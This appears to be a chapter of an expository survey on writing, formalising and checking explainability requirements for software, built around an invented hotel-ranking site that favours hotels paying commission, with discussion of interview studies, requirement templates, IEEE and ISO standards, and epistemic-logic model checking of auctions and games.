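Some conflicts remain even when the team knows how large each effect is. If the site discloses the commission and loses bookings for hotel A, the company bears the loss and travellers get the benefit. No measurement can show how much benefit to travellers would justify a given loss to the company. Somebody has to decide whose interests come first, and the catalogue does not help with that decision.

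### What news organisations do

Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed people who build news recommenders about how they deal with explanations. The 15 interviews covered nine organisations in Europe and North America, including the BBC, the LA Times and Der Spiegel. Seven of the nine personalised their news in some way. None said they used explainability algorithms, such as methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a recommendation. But one person from a product team guessed that the engineers "probably use everything", so the interviews may have missed some use.

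Three organisations had dashboards that showed editors what the recommender was doing. One interviewee found it "very compelling" to be able to show with real data how the system reflected the organisation's values. Another said that such tools helped editors spot inappropriate pairings of articles, and recalled that editors had objected when the recommender linked a report about arson attacks at a synagogue in New York to something about Holocaust Memorial Day. At the other organisations, engineers mostly looked for errors by hand, for example by picking a few users and checking what the system recommended to them.

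Several interviewees doubted that readers wanted explanations. One engineer said that only one person, a student interested in the subject, had contacted the organisation about its recommender in the first year. A data scientist said that the topic came up about twice a year, but that explanations would benefit only a small group of readers and would not set the organisation apart from its competitors. The data scientist also compared explanations to the controls that news sites had once given readers and then abandoned because the controls made it harder to promote stories the sites considered important.

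Others worried that explanations beside every article could be too much information, and that people could write them badly or manipulate them. One interviewee thought newsrooms might fear complaints from readers who disliked how their list of articles had been chosen, and summed this up as "don't poke the bear".

Other people favoured explanations. One engineer expected them to become more important, for both staff and readers, as algorithms took over more of the front page. One organisation was considering a "because you read" section, another already gave general reasons such as the reader's area, and a third planned experiments. But even supporters put other work first, such as improving the recommender or the data infrastructure. Small teams also made explanations harder to provide, and one organisation had a data science team of only four, without a specialist.

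The doubts about demand for explanations are less convincing than the practical objections, because Kareem and colleagues interviewed no readers. A single enquiry in a year shows only that readers rarely ask, and the fear of complaints even suggests that some readers would care if they knew how their list was made. The practical objections are stronger because the interviewees know how much time their teams have.

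One engineer gave a different reason for not needing explanations, which was that the organisation does not personalise its news and so has no black box to explain. This is partly right, because without personalisation the organisation does not have to explain what it has inferred about a reader, and readers can compare what they see. But a list that is the same for everyone can still be puzzling. Another engineer pointed out that a "most read" list usually counts reads from the last 24 hours, so at four in the afternoon the top article may be one that was popular the day before. Similarly, if the hotel site gave every traveller the same match ratings, commission would still affect the order.

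Kareem and colleagues recommend that news organisations start with dashboards for editors instead of complex explanations for readers. They also recommend developing explainability requirements together with the business rules, such as a rule that removes old weather stories, so that staff can trace when a rule has taken effect. This makes sense for a small team. On the hotel site, a dashboard could show how often commission changes which hotel comes first, which would help the team judge how much travellers need the note. But the dashboard doesn't help travellers until the company tells them what it shows, and the company has a reason not to, because it earns money from the commission.

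### What other practitioners weigh

*How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024) reports interviews with 14 machine-learning practitioners, most of whom worked in Germany. Nine mentioned that explainability conflicts with security and privacy, seven with accuracy, and six with performance and resources. One said that "better explainability leads to poor results". These are opinions rather than measurements, and a conflict that more people mentioned is not necessarily more serious.

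Unlike the people at the news organisations, some of these practitioners used explainability algorithms, mostly to explain models to technical colleagues. They had no standard method for explaining anything to end users. The difference may come from their customers and the law. Most of the 14 worked for companies that provide AI systems to others, several said that customers asked for explanations, and four named legal requirements. Kareem and colleagues do not list a legal duty to explain among the news organisations' reasons.

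The 2024 study gives internet search as a case where accuracy matters more than explainability. This is a good reason not to replace an accurate ranking model with a simpler one, but it doesn't count against disclosing commission, because the site can add the note without changing the ranking.

*Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) suggests that distrust is another reason companies rarely use these methods. Only one of its 42 interviews was with a practitioner who used explainability techniques in production to increase trust. Several other practitioners distrusted the tools because the explanations did not always make sense, and one found that the explanations got worse as a model used more inputs. Another, whose application was regulated, preferred a model that people could understand directly.

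Habiba and colleagues observed that the eight practitioners at Daimler Truck often gave explainability a lower priority than performance and safety, which were more concrete and easier to measure. The practitioners did this before anyone had discussed the drawbacks of explainability, especially in the brainstorming sessions, where the discussion drifted towards familiar properties of the system. When they later wrote explainability requirements, they were unsure how to make them measurable.

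## Writing an explainability requirement that can be tested

Suppose the hotel site's team has decided that the note about commission is worth including. "The ranking shall be explainable" is too vague to test, so the team has to write a requirement that rules out the wrong designs.

### Reply, explain or change the system

*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Martin Obaidi and five colleagues, June 2026) is a guide to this step. It distinguishes three types of requirement: replying to the user directly through a support or feedback channel, putting an explanation in the app, and changing the system so that users no longer need an explanation.

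Direct replies can be enough. *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* applies the 2021 definition of explainability to a navigation app, whose route guidance is explainable to a road user only if someone on the support team can help them understand it, through a support article or an answer in the app store. Such support doesn't help travellers who don't know to ask about the commission. The hotel site could remove the need for an explanation by taking commission out of the score, but that would cost the company money, so the remaining option is an explanation on the results page.

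### Goal graphs

A softgoal graph, like those the practitioners at Daimler Truck drew, can help a team turn a quality into a design. The team writes the quality at the top, splits it into smaller goals that people can judge separately, and puts possible features underneath.

On the hotel site, the top goal might be that travellers understand the order of the results. This splits into two goals, knowing which factors count in general and knowing why the first hotel in their own search is first. A paragraph in the terms and conditions helps with the general goal if travellers read it. A note beside hotel A helps them understand their own search and also tells them that commission counts. Displaying every hotel's ratings would help with both goals, but the team picks the note because the ratings would compromise two other goals, keeping the page uncluttered and keeping the formula secret.

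The graph records why the team made this choice, which is useful if somebody later wants to remove the note. But the word "understand" at the top is still vague, so testers cannot work from the graph alone.

*Supplementary Material for Research Paper 'Requirements on Explanations'* (Chazette, Klös and colleagues, 2022) gives further details of a quality framework that adds evaluation to this kind of analysis. According to *In Terms of Explainability*, the framework links the dependencies, characteristics and evaluation methods of explainability requirements. The characteristics include an explanation's medium, its style and whether it is contrastive, meaning it explains why one thing happened instead of another. The note about commission is contrastive because it explains why hotel A is first instead of hotel B.

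The researchers tried the framework on a navigation app and reported that the resulting explanations increased use, acceptance and satisfaction. These don't measure understanding, so the hotel team would still have to pick an evaluation method that does.

### Sentence templates

A template is a sentence with gaps for the things an engineer might forget. *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context* (Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a system that uses sensors to recognise the current phase of an operation and sends this to a tablet in the operating theatre. Slightly shortened, it reads: "As *addressee*, I want to receive explanations about *aspect* from *explainer* in *context*." The gaps are variables from the 2021 definition, and each comes with questions for the engineer, such as who the target groups are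 and whether the information is useful to them.

Under the original requirement N11, the system had to catch errors and log "meaningful error messages". In the version based on the template, a surgeon wants to receive explanations of an error from a user interface "in an intuitive and understandable framework". This is better in one respect, because a log that only programmers can read no longer meets the requirement. But the template's slot for context now holds a desired quality, and nobody can test "intuitive" as it stands. The new version also doesn't specify when the surgeon should see the explanation, which matters during an operation.

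An expert who reviewed the new version found it more specific than the old one but worried about its length. The expert also thought developers would rely on text, while clinicians would prefer screen mock-ups.

A technical expert on the project then used the template to specify four requirements and derive ten more. Writing all 14 took 30 minutes of the five and a quarter hours in total. Most of the time was spent learning the method, deciding which requirements called for explanations, and drawing example scenarios. The expert found the template clear, but one person's experience on one project does not show whether developers build better explanations from requirements written this way.

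### Ten properties of a well-written requirement

Version N11 shows that an engineer can fill every gap in a template and still write a vague requirement. *From Quality Properties to Practice* offers a guideline for the wording. The paper collected 24 properties of good requirements from eight sources, checked them against interviews with three developers, and dropped three that were hard to rate separately. Twenty practitioners rated the remaining 21 for usefulness and picked the five most and five least important. Nearly all the ratings were high, as one would expect for properties such as clarity, so the picks distinguished the properties better than the ratings did. The researchers kept ten of the 21.

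In this table, the faulty examples are invented.

| Property | Instruction, shortened | Wording that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguity | Use precise terms | "The note shall appear at an appropriate time" |
| Clarity, understandability and readability | Write short, active sentences in plain language | "Commission-related ranking effects, where such exist, shall be made apparent" |
| Verifiability | Give measurable criteria | "The note shall be user-friendly" |
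| Structuredness | Follow a template | A paragraph of mixed wishes from a meeting |
| Singularity | Cover one thing at a time | "The site shall explain the order and the resort fees" |
| Objectivity | Leave out judgements | "The site shall give a good reason for the order" |
| Terminological clarity | Define terms | "The site shall name the relevant factors" |
| Completeness | State the actor, trigger, behaviour and outcome | "The site shall display a note" |

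Clarity, understandability and readability share a row because their instructions are nearly the same. The guideline leaves out correctness, although it was among the practitioners' top choices, because nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a requirement matches what users need. That is reasonable in a guide to wording, but a requirement can have all ten properties and still be useless. For example, "When the results page appears, the site shall display the first hotel's match rating beside its name" is clear and easy to test, but travellers would learn nothing about the commission from the rating.

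#### Testing the tool

The researchers built the guideline into a tool that uses the language model GPT-4o-mini to draft a requirement, score it on each property and suggest corrections. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three more with the tool. The average time fell by 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds.

Everyone used the tool second, so part of the gain may come from practice. The size of the effect is very uncertain: after allowing for differences between participants, the estimated reduction was about 34%, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 57%. People also had the guideline when they wrote by hand, so the study tests only the tool, not the guideline. A saving of 26 seconds matters little if writing is as small a part of the work as it was in the medical project.

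Eighteen software developers then rated both sets of requirements on a scale from −3 to 3. The median rating for whether the wording would help them implement the requirement was 1.5 for the handwritten versions and 2 for the tool's. The median rating for how well the requirement was written was 1 for both. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few raters the study could easily have missed a real one.

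The researchers also examined the two lowest-rated requirements written with the tool. The first, ER 11, called for explanations in a mathematics app to make its interface "easier to understand". It suggested tooltips, an introduction for new users, clear error messages and reasons for permission requests. It did not specify which parts of the interface were confusing, when the explanations should appear or how to check that they worked, so a developer could claim to have met the requirement by adding a tooltip to every button.

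The second, ER 17, required "error-free" information about quantities of juice in a shopping list and included a note that developers could follow the iOS version because it seemed more advanced. The user had apparently found a fault in the app, which the company should fix rather than explain. The tool had reworded the complaint, but no one had asked whether it concerned explainability.

Even these two requirements got slightly positive ratings, with a median of 1.0 for how much ER 11 would help with implementation and 0.5 for how well ER 17 was written. So developers may approve of a requirement that nobody can test. A simpler check is to ask a tester to write a test for the requirement. For ER 11, the tester would have to ask what "easier" meant.

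### Levels of explainability

A team can require a system to reach a certain level of explainability instead of describing each explanation separately. *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems* (Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, 2023) proposes four levels. At level 1, the system explains nothing. At level 2, it recognises that something needs explaining and collects data about the factors involved. At level 3, it explains individual cases. At level 4, it explains how changes in the factors affect the result on average.

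Each level has requirements of its own. For level 3, the system must express its explanation as a sum of the effects of measurable factors. On the hotel site, this is easy to do for hotel A's lead over hotel B:

commission (+0.16) + match (−0.10) + value (−0.03) = +0.03

A higher level is not always better for the person who gets the explanation. An auditor would find level 4 more useful, but a traveller choosing between three hotels needs level 3.

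Bersani and colleagues also define when a system meets an explainability requirement. If *Q* is the measured quality of an explanation and *ε* is the lowest quality that the people concerned will accept, the requirement is:

*Q* ≥ *ε*

To use the formula, a team must choose both a measure and a threshold. In one example, a nurse who works alongside a hospital robot rates a sample of its explanations from 1 to 5, and the average must reach 4. This requirement is easy to test, but the ratings measure the nurse's opinion. On the hotel site, travellers might well give the explanation "matches your tastes" a 4 because it is short and friendly.

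It is also unclear who should choose the threshold for a website with thousands of users. The company will probably choose it, and a low threshold suits them. The team should at least fix the threshold before the test, so that nobody can lower it to fit the results.

#### The IEEE standard on transparency

The standard IEEE 7001-2021 has separate levels of transparency for different groups of people. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the draft on which the standard is based in *IEEE P7001*. The draft covers users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. This table summarises the paper's simplified version of the levels for robots.

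| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A dated log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "Why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes major decisions |
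| 4 | A function that answers "What would you do if…?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Testers only have to establish whether the system has the property that a level requires. Two testers should usually agree on this, but they could agree that the hotel site has a "Why this order?" function even if no traveller understood its answers. The draft defines transparency as honest information that is relevant to the causes of a decision and meaningful to the person who receives it. The answer "Matches your tastes" should therefore fail, but the test requires somebody to judge what is relevant and meaningful.

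Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. Winfield and colleagues warn that calling such a system "compliant" without listing its level for each group would be misleading. A team that uses the standard should likewise specify a level for each group in its requirements. The hotel site might aim for the equivalent of level 3 for travellers and level 4 for auditors, who would need a log of the ratings and weights behind each list.

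#### What the ISO/IEC standards cover

International standards on software quality give less help. As Kücherer and colleagues note, explainability is not yet part of ISO/IEC 25010, the general quality model. ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO/IEC, 2023) extends that model to AI systems. It defines transparency as the degree to which the people concerned receive appropriate information about the system, and treats it as part of usability and of user satisfaction. It does not define explainability separately, but mentions it in a note listing things that help reduce risks to society.

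A second edition may not change this. The draft's table of contents, published by the German standards body DIN (2025), has headings for transparency but none for explainability. ISO still listed the edition as a draft in June 2026.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines explainability as a property of an AI system that enables a given audience to "comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". It describes methods for achieving this and gives guidance on when to use them. It also lists the properties of an explanation need, including the audience's expertise and the scope, completeness and depth of the information. An engineer can use these as headings, but the team still has to decide how many travellers must understand the note.

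### The hotel requirement, step by step

Any site that explains something to someone meets the requirement "The ranking shall be explainable." The team can improve this requirement by adding one element at a time. The middle column of this table, read from top to bottom, is the finished requirement.

| Element | What the team writes | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect | The site shall explain why the first hotel in a search is first | A help page about filters, or a general description of the formula |
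| Addressee | to travellers with no technical training | An explanation that only an engineer or auditor could follow |
| Trigger | whenever it displays results in which another hotel would be first if commission did not count. | An explanation in the confirmation email, or only on request |
| Content | The explanation shall state that commission put the hotel first, and name the hotel that would otherwise be first. | "Matches your tastes" |
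| Form | It shall appear beside the first hotel, be visible without a click and have at most 25 words. | A paragraph in the terms and conditions, or a link that few people open |
| Acceptance criterion | After seeing the results page, at least 80% of test customers shall name commission as the factor whose removal would change the first result. | A note that meets all the other conditions but that travellers misread |

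For the three hotels, the note could be these 18 words: "Hotel A is listed first because it pays us more commission. Without commission, hotel B would be first."

The trigger applies only when commission changes the first result. A traveller's friend who gets hotel B first, with a score of 0.67, would see no note, because hotel B would be first without the commission too. The team could also require notes for changes further down the list, but that should be a separate requirement, because testers would need different examples and a different question.

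#### Choosing the test question

The question in the acceptance criterion has only one right answer for the three hotels. Without commission, hotel B comes first. Hotel A stays first without match (scores of 0.35 for A, 0.29 for C and 0.22 for B) and without value (0.50 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.27 for C).

On some results pages, the question would have more than one right answer. On the friend's page, for example, removing either match or value would put hotel A first. The team therefore has to specify which pages it will use in the test and check beforehand that each has only one right answer.

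The requirement also has to allow for guessing. If the test offers the three factors as options, a customer who understood nothing has a one in three chance of picking commission. Suppose 70% of customers understand the note and the other 30% guess. A third of the guessers, or 10% of all customers, will be right by luck, so 80% will answer correctly. If the team wants 80% to *understand* the note, it needs about 87% correct answers.

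Customers could also pass by repeating the word "commission" from the note. The team could add a question that the note doesn't answer directly, such as whether hotel A would still be first if it paid as little commission as hotel B. The correct answer is no, because hotel A's score would fall to 0.49 and it would come last.

#### A separate requirement for auditors

An auditor who wants to know how commission affected rankings last March can't find out from the note. The team needs a second requirement, for example: "For 12 months after each search, the site shall keep the hotels' ratings, the weights and the order displayed, without the traveller's name. An auditor shall be able to recompute the order of any 100 stored searches without error." The two requirements differ in addressee, aspect and acceptance criterion, so combining them would make both harder to test.

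### Where over-specification begins

*From Quality Properties to Practice* warns that an over-specified requirement can be infeasible or too restrictive. Suppose the hotel site's team prescribed the note's exact wording, its colour and the software component that generates it. Designers could not then use a clearer sentence or a small diagram, even if more customers understood it. If the requirement also stated that commission has a weight of 0.2, the team would have to rewrite it every time the company changed that weight.

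To find such details, the team can imagine a design that passes the customer test but breaks one of the other conditions, and ask whether it would reject that design. The team would reject an explanation behind a link, because few travellers would click it outside a test. It might accept a note of 30 words. If the 25-word limit is meant to keep the page uncluttered, it belongs with the site's usability requirements, where designers can weigh it against everything else on the page.

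The condition on content is worth keeping, although it limits the designers and the same reasoning could justify dropping it. A note that leaves out the commission would presumably fail the customer test anyway, but that test is slow and covers only a few results pages, whereas software can check on every page whether the note names the right hotel.

General lists of requirements can also lead a team to ask for too much. *In Terms of Explainability* lists nine requirements, one of which is that a system should be able to adapt the timing and scope of its explanations. This makes sense for a traffic-management system that has to warn some drivers in advance and answer others on the spot. The hotel site only has to explain one thing at one moment, so meeting this requirement would add options that nobody needs.

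Winfield and colleagues show how to resist this with an invented hospital cleaning robot. Its specification requires a manual and an interactive guide for users. It also states that the "Why did you just do that?" function is not required because the robot has only a few behaviours, and lights and sounds indicate which one it is performing. The hotel team could likewise record that travellers don't get a "What would happen if…?" function because the note already names the hotel that would be first without commission. If the company later adds ten more factors to the formula, that reason may no longer hold, and the team will know which decision to reconsider.

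## Stating the requirement in logic and checking it automatically

A computer can check an explainability requirement on every page that a model of the hotel site can produce, but only if the team writes the requirement in a language with exact rules. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) presents such a language and a program that checks systems against it.

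The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have long used logic to limit the flow of information to particular people. Finkbeiner and colleagues treat explainability as a required flow of information. Whenever an outcome occurs, the person affected must know its cause. This definition depends on knowledge, which logicians can define exactly, rather than on understanding, as the natural-language definitions do.

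### The formula

An agent is anyone who acts in the system or observes it. A run is one complete history of what the agents and the system do, step by step. The central requirement, Internal Causal Explainability (ICE), is a formula about all the runs of a system:

□ (ψ → ∃X. Kₐ (X ⇝ ψ, over Act(a)))

| Symbol | Reading |
|---|---|
| □ | At every moment |
| ψ → | if the outcome ψ occurs, then |
| ∃X | there is some X such that |
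| Kₐ | agent *a* knows that |
| X ⇝ ψ | X is the cause of ψ, |
| over Act(a) | counting only *a*'s own actions |

Read from top to bottom, the right-hand column is the whole requirement in English.

An agent *knows* something if it is true in every run consistent with everything the agent has observed so far. To find the *cause* of an outcome, one looks for the smallest changes to the agent's actions that would have prevented the outcome while everyone else's actions stayed the same. The cause is the feature of the agent's behaviour that those changes would remove.

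Because "there is some X" comes before "knows" in the formula, the agent has to know of one particular X that it is the cause. If the order were reversed, the agent would only have to know that the outcome had some cause, which explains little.

### A Dutch auction

The main example is a Dutch auction, in which the price starts high and falls at every step until somebody bids. The first bidder wins, and ties are broken at random. Suppose Bidder 2 bids at step 2, Bidders 1 and 3 bid at step 3, and Bidder 2 wins. Bidder 1 could have won by bidding at step 1, or by bidding at step 2 and winning the tie with Bidder 2. If only Bidder 1's actions are considered, the cause of the loss is that they did not bid at step 1 or step 2.

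In the blind auction, Bidder 1 can see only whether the auction is open, what they have bid and whether they have won. They would have seen the same if Bidder 2 had bid at step 1. In that run, however, a bid at step 2 would have come too late, so the cause of the loss is only that Bidder 1 did not bid at step 1. Because no single X is the cause in both runs, Bidder 1 does not know the cause, and the blind auction fails ICE.

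In the public version, everyone sees every bid, so Bidder 1 can tell the two runs apart and the auction satisfies ICE. This also holds for ties, because if Bidder 1 ties for the winning bid and loses by chance, they know they could have won with the same bids.

The third version hides the other bids but sends everyone a signal when the first bid arrives. Bidder 1 sees the signal at step 2 and can work out that a bid at step 1 or 2 could have won. People would not normally call this signal an explanation, but it satisfies ICE because it rules out the run in which somebody bid at step 1.

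The bidders may also want privacy. In this formula, ¬ means "not" and b₂ means that Bidder 2 is placing a bid:

□ ¬K₁(b₂)

The privacy requirement is that Bidder 1 never knows that Bidder 2 is bidding. The blind auction satisfies this requirement, but the public auction does not. With three bidders, the auction with the signal satisfies ICE, and it also satisfies the privacy requirement because the first bid could have come from Bidder 3. With two bidders, it violates the privacy requirement, because if the signal comes when Bidder 1 has not bid, Bidder 1 knows that the bid is Bidder 2's.

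Finkbeiner and colleagues describe the privacy requirement as hiding *whether* Bidder 2 bids, but their formula hides only bids, not the absence of bids. While the auction is open and no signal has come, Bidder 1 knows that nobody has bid, including Bidder 2. To hide the absence of a bid as well, a team would have to add □ ¬K₁(¬b₂), and the auction with the signal would then fail the requirement.

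Engineers in other fields also have to reveal some facts and conceal others. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) gives the example of fault diagnosis, in which an observer must eventually know that a fault has occurred. The matching confidentiality requirement is that an observer never knows that a secret event has occurred.

### Internal, external and full explainability

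ICE covers only what the agent could have done differently. Finkbeiner and colleagues define two more versions by changing which actions count as causes. External Causal Explainability (ECE) counts everyone's actions except the agent's own, and Full Causal Explainability (FCE) counts all actions.

Rock Paper Scissors shows how the three versions differ. Each player sees only their own move and the outcome. A player who loses with rock knows that the opponent played paper, so the ordinary game satisfies all three versions. Some people add a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. A player who loses with rock then cannot tell whether the opponent played paper, which scissors would have beaten, or the well, which paper would have beaten. With the well added, the game fails ICE because the player does not know which move would have won. It still satisfies ECE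 because the player knows which moves by the opponent would have let them win.

FCE implies both ICE and ECE because the cause over some of the actions is the part of the full cause in which all other actions stay as they were. If the full cause is the same in every run that looks the same to the agent, this part is the same too, so an agent who knows the full cause also knows the narrower ones. The reverse does not hold, as the program's results on the auctions show.

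| Auction | ICE | ECE | FCE | Bidder 2's bids stay private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | No | No | No | Yes |
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| With a signal at the first bid | Yes | No | No | Only with three or more bidders |

The auction with the signal fails ECE because Bidder 1 cannot tell whose bid beat theirs. It therefore balances explainability and privacy only for bidders who want to know what they themselves should have done.

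### Why a single run is not enough

A tester can check "The results shall appear within one second" one run at a time, and a single slow run proves a violation. To check explainability, a tester has to compare runs. The same sequence of bids and the same winner can occur in the blind auction and in the public one, but Bidder 1 can rule out different alternative runs in each.

*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) illustrates this with a hiring system. In each round, an applicant applies for a job in accounting, sales or IT, while a recruiter picks a preferred job and a preferred gender. The applicant gets an offer if both match. The applicant sees the recruiter's preferences after the decision in the explainable version, but never in the unexplainable one.

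Suppose a woman applies for IT when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. In the explainable version, she knows that she would have got an offer if she had applied for sales. In the unexplainable version, as far as she knows, the recruiter might have wanted a woman for accounting, and an application for sales would then have failed too. She knows only that some other application would have succeeded, not which one. Finkbeiner and Siber define a weak version of explainability that requires only this knowledge.

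Both hiring systems allow exactly the same choices and offers, so nobody could tell them apart from a record of these events alone. Explainability is a property of a whole set of runs, which computer scientists call a hyperproperty. It involves two comparisons. The first, for knowledge, is between the actual run and others that look the same to the agent. The second, for causes, is between each of those runs and runs in which somebody acted differently.

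The hiring example also shows that somebody has to decide which alternatives count. "You would have got the job as a man" may be true, but the applicant can hardly act on it. Finkbeiner and Siber can exclude such alternatives from an applicant's point of view. Even the system that reveals the recruiter's preferences then fails their internal requirement, because in some rounds only a change of gender would have led to an offer. They call this requirement ICE too, but here the C stands for "counterfactual", and the formula lists possible alternatives instead of defining a cause.

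### The commission is somebody else's action

On the hotel site, the traveller's own actions include searching and entering preferences. Agreeing to pay the commission is a hotel owner's action. ICE therefore does not require the traveller to know that the commission is a cause, but ECE and FCE do.

A small invented model makes the difference clear. The traveller can tick a box marked "quiet", which raises hotel B's match from 0.8 to 0.9. Hotel A's owner pays the top commission, improves the rooms, or does neither. Better rooms raise hotel A's value rating from 0.5 to 1.0, and without the top commission its commission rating is 0.2. The traveller knows the formula and all these possibilities, but the page shows only the order of the hotels. If the traveller leaves the box empty, these are the results:

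| What hotel A's owner does | Hotel A's score | Hotel B's score | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the top commission | 0.65 | 0.62 | A |
| Improves the rooms | 0.64 | 0.62 | A |
| Neither | 0.49 | 0.62 | B |

If the traveller ticks the box, hotel B scores 0.67 and comes first in every case. A traveller who sees hotel A in first place therefore knows that ticking the box would have changed the result. The bare list satisfies ICE, but it fails ECE and FCE because the traveller cannot tell whether better rooms or commission put hotel A first.

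Suppose the site adds the note from the written requirement. The note appears only when another hotel would be first if commission did not count. It appears if the owner pays the top commission but not if the owner improves the rooms, because hotel A would then lead 0.60 to 0.58 even without commission. The traveller can tell the two cases apart, and the site satisfies all three versions.

The site would also fail ECE if it instead showed the same note whenever hotel A came first, because the traveller could not tell from the note whether commission had decided the order. A tester who checked only a search in which commission had decided the order would miss this failure, because the note would be correct in that case.

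The auction could keep the bidders' identities secret because Bidder 1 did not need to know them. If hotel A's owner insists that travellers never learn about the top commission, the hotel site faces a conflict, because that commission is the cause that ECE requires travellers to know. No design can satisfy both demands as long as commission can put hotel A first. A formal check would expose this conflict early.

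### How the program checks a system

The program uses model checking, which determines whether every run of a finite model satisfies a formula. Engineers supply the model, which lists the system's possible states, the steps between them, and what each agent can do and observe.

The words "there is some X" cause the main difficulty, because X can be any set of action sequences. No algorithm can decide every case for logics that allow an unrestricted search over such sets. Finkbeiner and colleagues avoid the search by using the fact that an outcome has exactly one cause at any given moment of a run. The program then only has to check whether that cause is the same in all runs that look alike to the agent.

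It does this by checking whether each possible sequence of actions belongs to the cause in all of those runs or in none of them. In the blind auction, suppose Bidder 1 had also bid at step 2. They would still have lost in the run where Bidder 2 bid at step 1, but might have won in the run where Bidder 2 bid at step 2. This sequence belongs to the cause of the loss in one run but not the other, so the causes differ and the auction fails the check.

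In a correction, Finkbeiner and colleagues withdraw their claim that the algorithm works for every formula in their logic. If the part of a formula after "there is some X" contains an "or", several different sets may fit, and the algorithm can pass a system that should fail. The corrected paper restricts the algorithm to a part of the logic without this problem, which includes ICE, ECE, FCE and the privacy requirements.

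### Results and running times

Finkbeiner and colleagues tested a prototype on a computer with an M3 Pro processor. Checking an auction against ICE took between 0.78 and 0.86 seconds with two bidders, and between 7.24 and 8.03 seconds with five. The slowest check of any auction took 10.4 seconds. Privacy checks were quicker, taking at most 1.21 seconds.

They also tested a cooperative game in which each player chooses heads or tails, and everyone wins if all the coins match. Each player sees only their own coin and the outcome. With more than two players, this game fails all three versions of explainability. The researchers then added a signal that a player receives when theirs is the only coin that does not match. This made the game satisfy ICE for any number of players, but the coins were no longer private, since a player who gets the signal knows that everyone else chose the opposite side.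 The prototype could still check a model with 12 players, which has 4,096 transitions, or possible steps between states.

The time needed to check ICE, ECE and FCE grows polynomially with the size of the model, which is manageable, but the model itself can grow very fast. In the auctions, each extra bidder roughly doubled the time needed to check ICE. At that rate, checking an auction with 26 bidders, one for each hotel on an average page in the Expedia data, would take about six months.

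Formulas that nest operators for knowledge and causes can be far harder to check. The worst-case computation is a tower of exponents, such as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and the tower gets taller with each level of nesting. A team is unlikely to need such formulas for a note on a results page, but might need them to specify what one agent knows about another agent's knowledge.

Checking can take less computation if it uses a simpler notion than a cause. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) studies sufficient reasons, which are events that guarantee an outcome whatever else happens. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits and breaks it first. Her throw is the actual cause, but both throws are sufficient reasons because either would have been enough to break the bottle.

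In seven test cases, the prototype took about 0.4 seconds to confirm a proposed sufficient reason, while an existing tool for actual causes took between 0.5 and 20 seconds. In two of the cases, the existing tool found that the proposed reason was not an actual cause, so the result can depend on which definition is used. The prototype is not yet an automated tool. It explains the outcome of a given run, which might help a team understand why the run went wrong. It does not replace a check of explainability, because it does not check what anybody knows.

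### Small models and perfect reasoners

Even the invented hotel site is too large to model directly. It has three hotels with three ratings each, and if each of the nine ratings can take eleven values from 0 to 1, there are 11⁹ combinations, or about 2.4 billion. The team would have to group them into a few cases, as the model with the "quiet" box does, and the program's result would apply only to those cases. If the team forgot to model the adverts that owners can also buy, the check could not reveal that the site fails to explain them.

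*In Terms of Explainability* lists as a separate requirement that engineers be able to model the user, the surroundings, the system and the explanation. This is hard when a neural network produces the scores. Finkbeiner and colleagues think their insights may be easier to apply to systems with a readable structure, such as decision trees, than to black boxes.

The agents in these models are also much better reasoners than real people. They know every possible run of the system, remember everything they have observed and draw every conclusion that follows from it. Suppose that, in the small model, hotel A's owner could not improve the rooms. Hotel A could then come first only by paying the top commission, and a perfect reasoner would deduce this from the list alone. The site would satisfy ICE, ECE and FCE without any note, although hardly any real traveller would suspect the commission.

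The logic also does not distinguish what people can see from what they notice. If the note counts as visible in the model, it passes even in tiny grey print. Finkbeiner and Siber say they do not address how to present an explanation or which explanations are relevant to a human user.

A failed check is therefore more informative than a passed one. If the model is accurate and a perfect reasoner cannot work out from the page why hotel A is first, a real traveller cannot either, so the team can reject the design without testing it with people. If the design passes, the team still has to run those tests.

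## Producing an explanation and checking that it is true to the system

A formal model assumes that the right explanatory note appears, but on the real hotel site, engineers have to write software that works out why the first hotel is first in each search and shows the reason on the page. If the software picks the wrong reason, travellers will probably not notice, because a false explanation can sound as sensible as a true one. Researchers therefore ask how *faithful* an explanation is, meaning how far it names what determined the output.

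### From the log to the sentence

*Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) divides the process of producing an explanation into four steps: monitor, analyse, build and explain. This framework, called MAB-EX, is adapted from an IBM design for systems that adjust their own behaviour. Engineers can add it to almost any existing system. The survey *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) describes later extensions, including one in which a digital twin of the system generates the explanations.

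The original example is a driver-assistance system at roadworks. Cars approaching the narrow stretch register with a controller, which tells each one to go or stop. One driver has to stop although the road ahead looks free, and wonders why.

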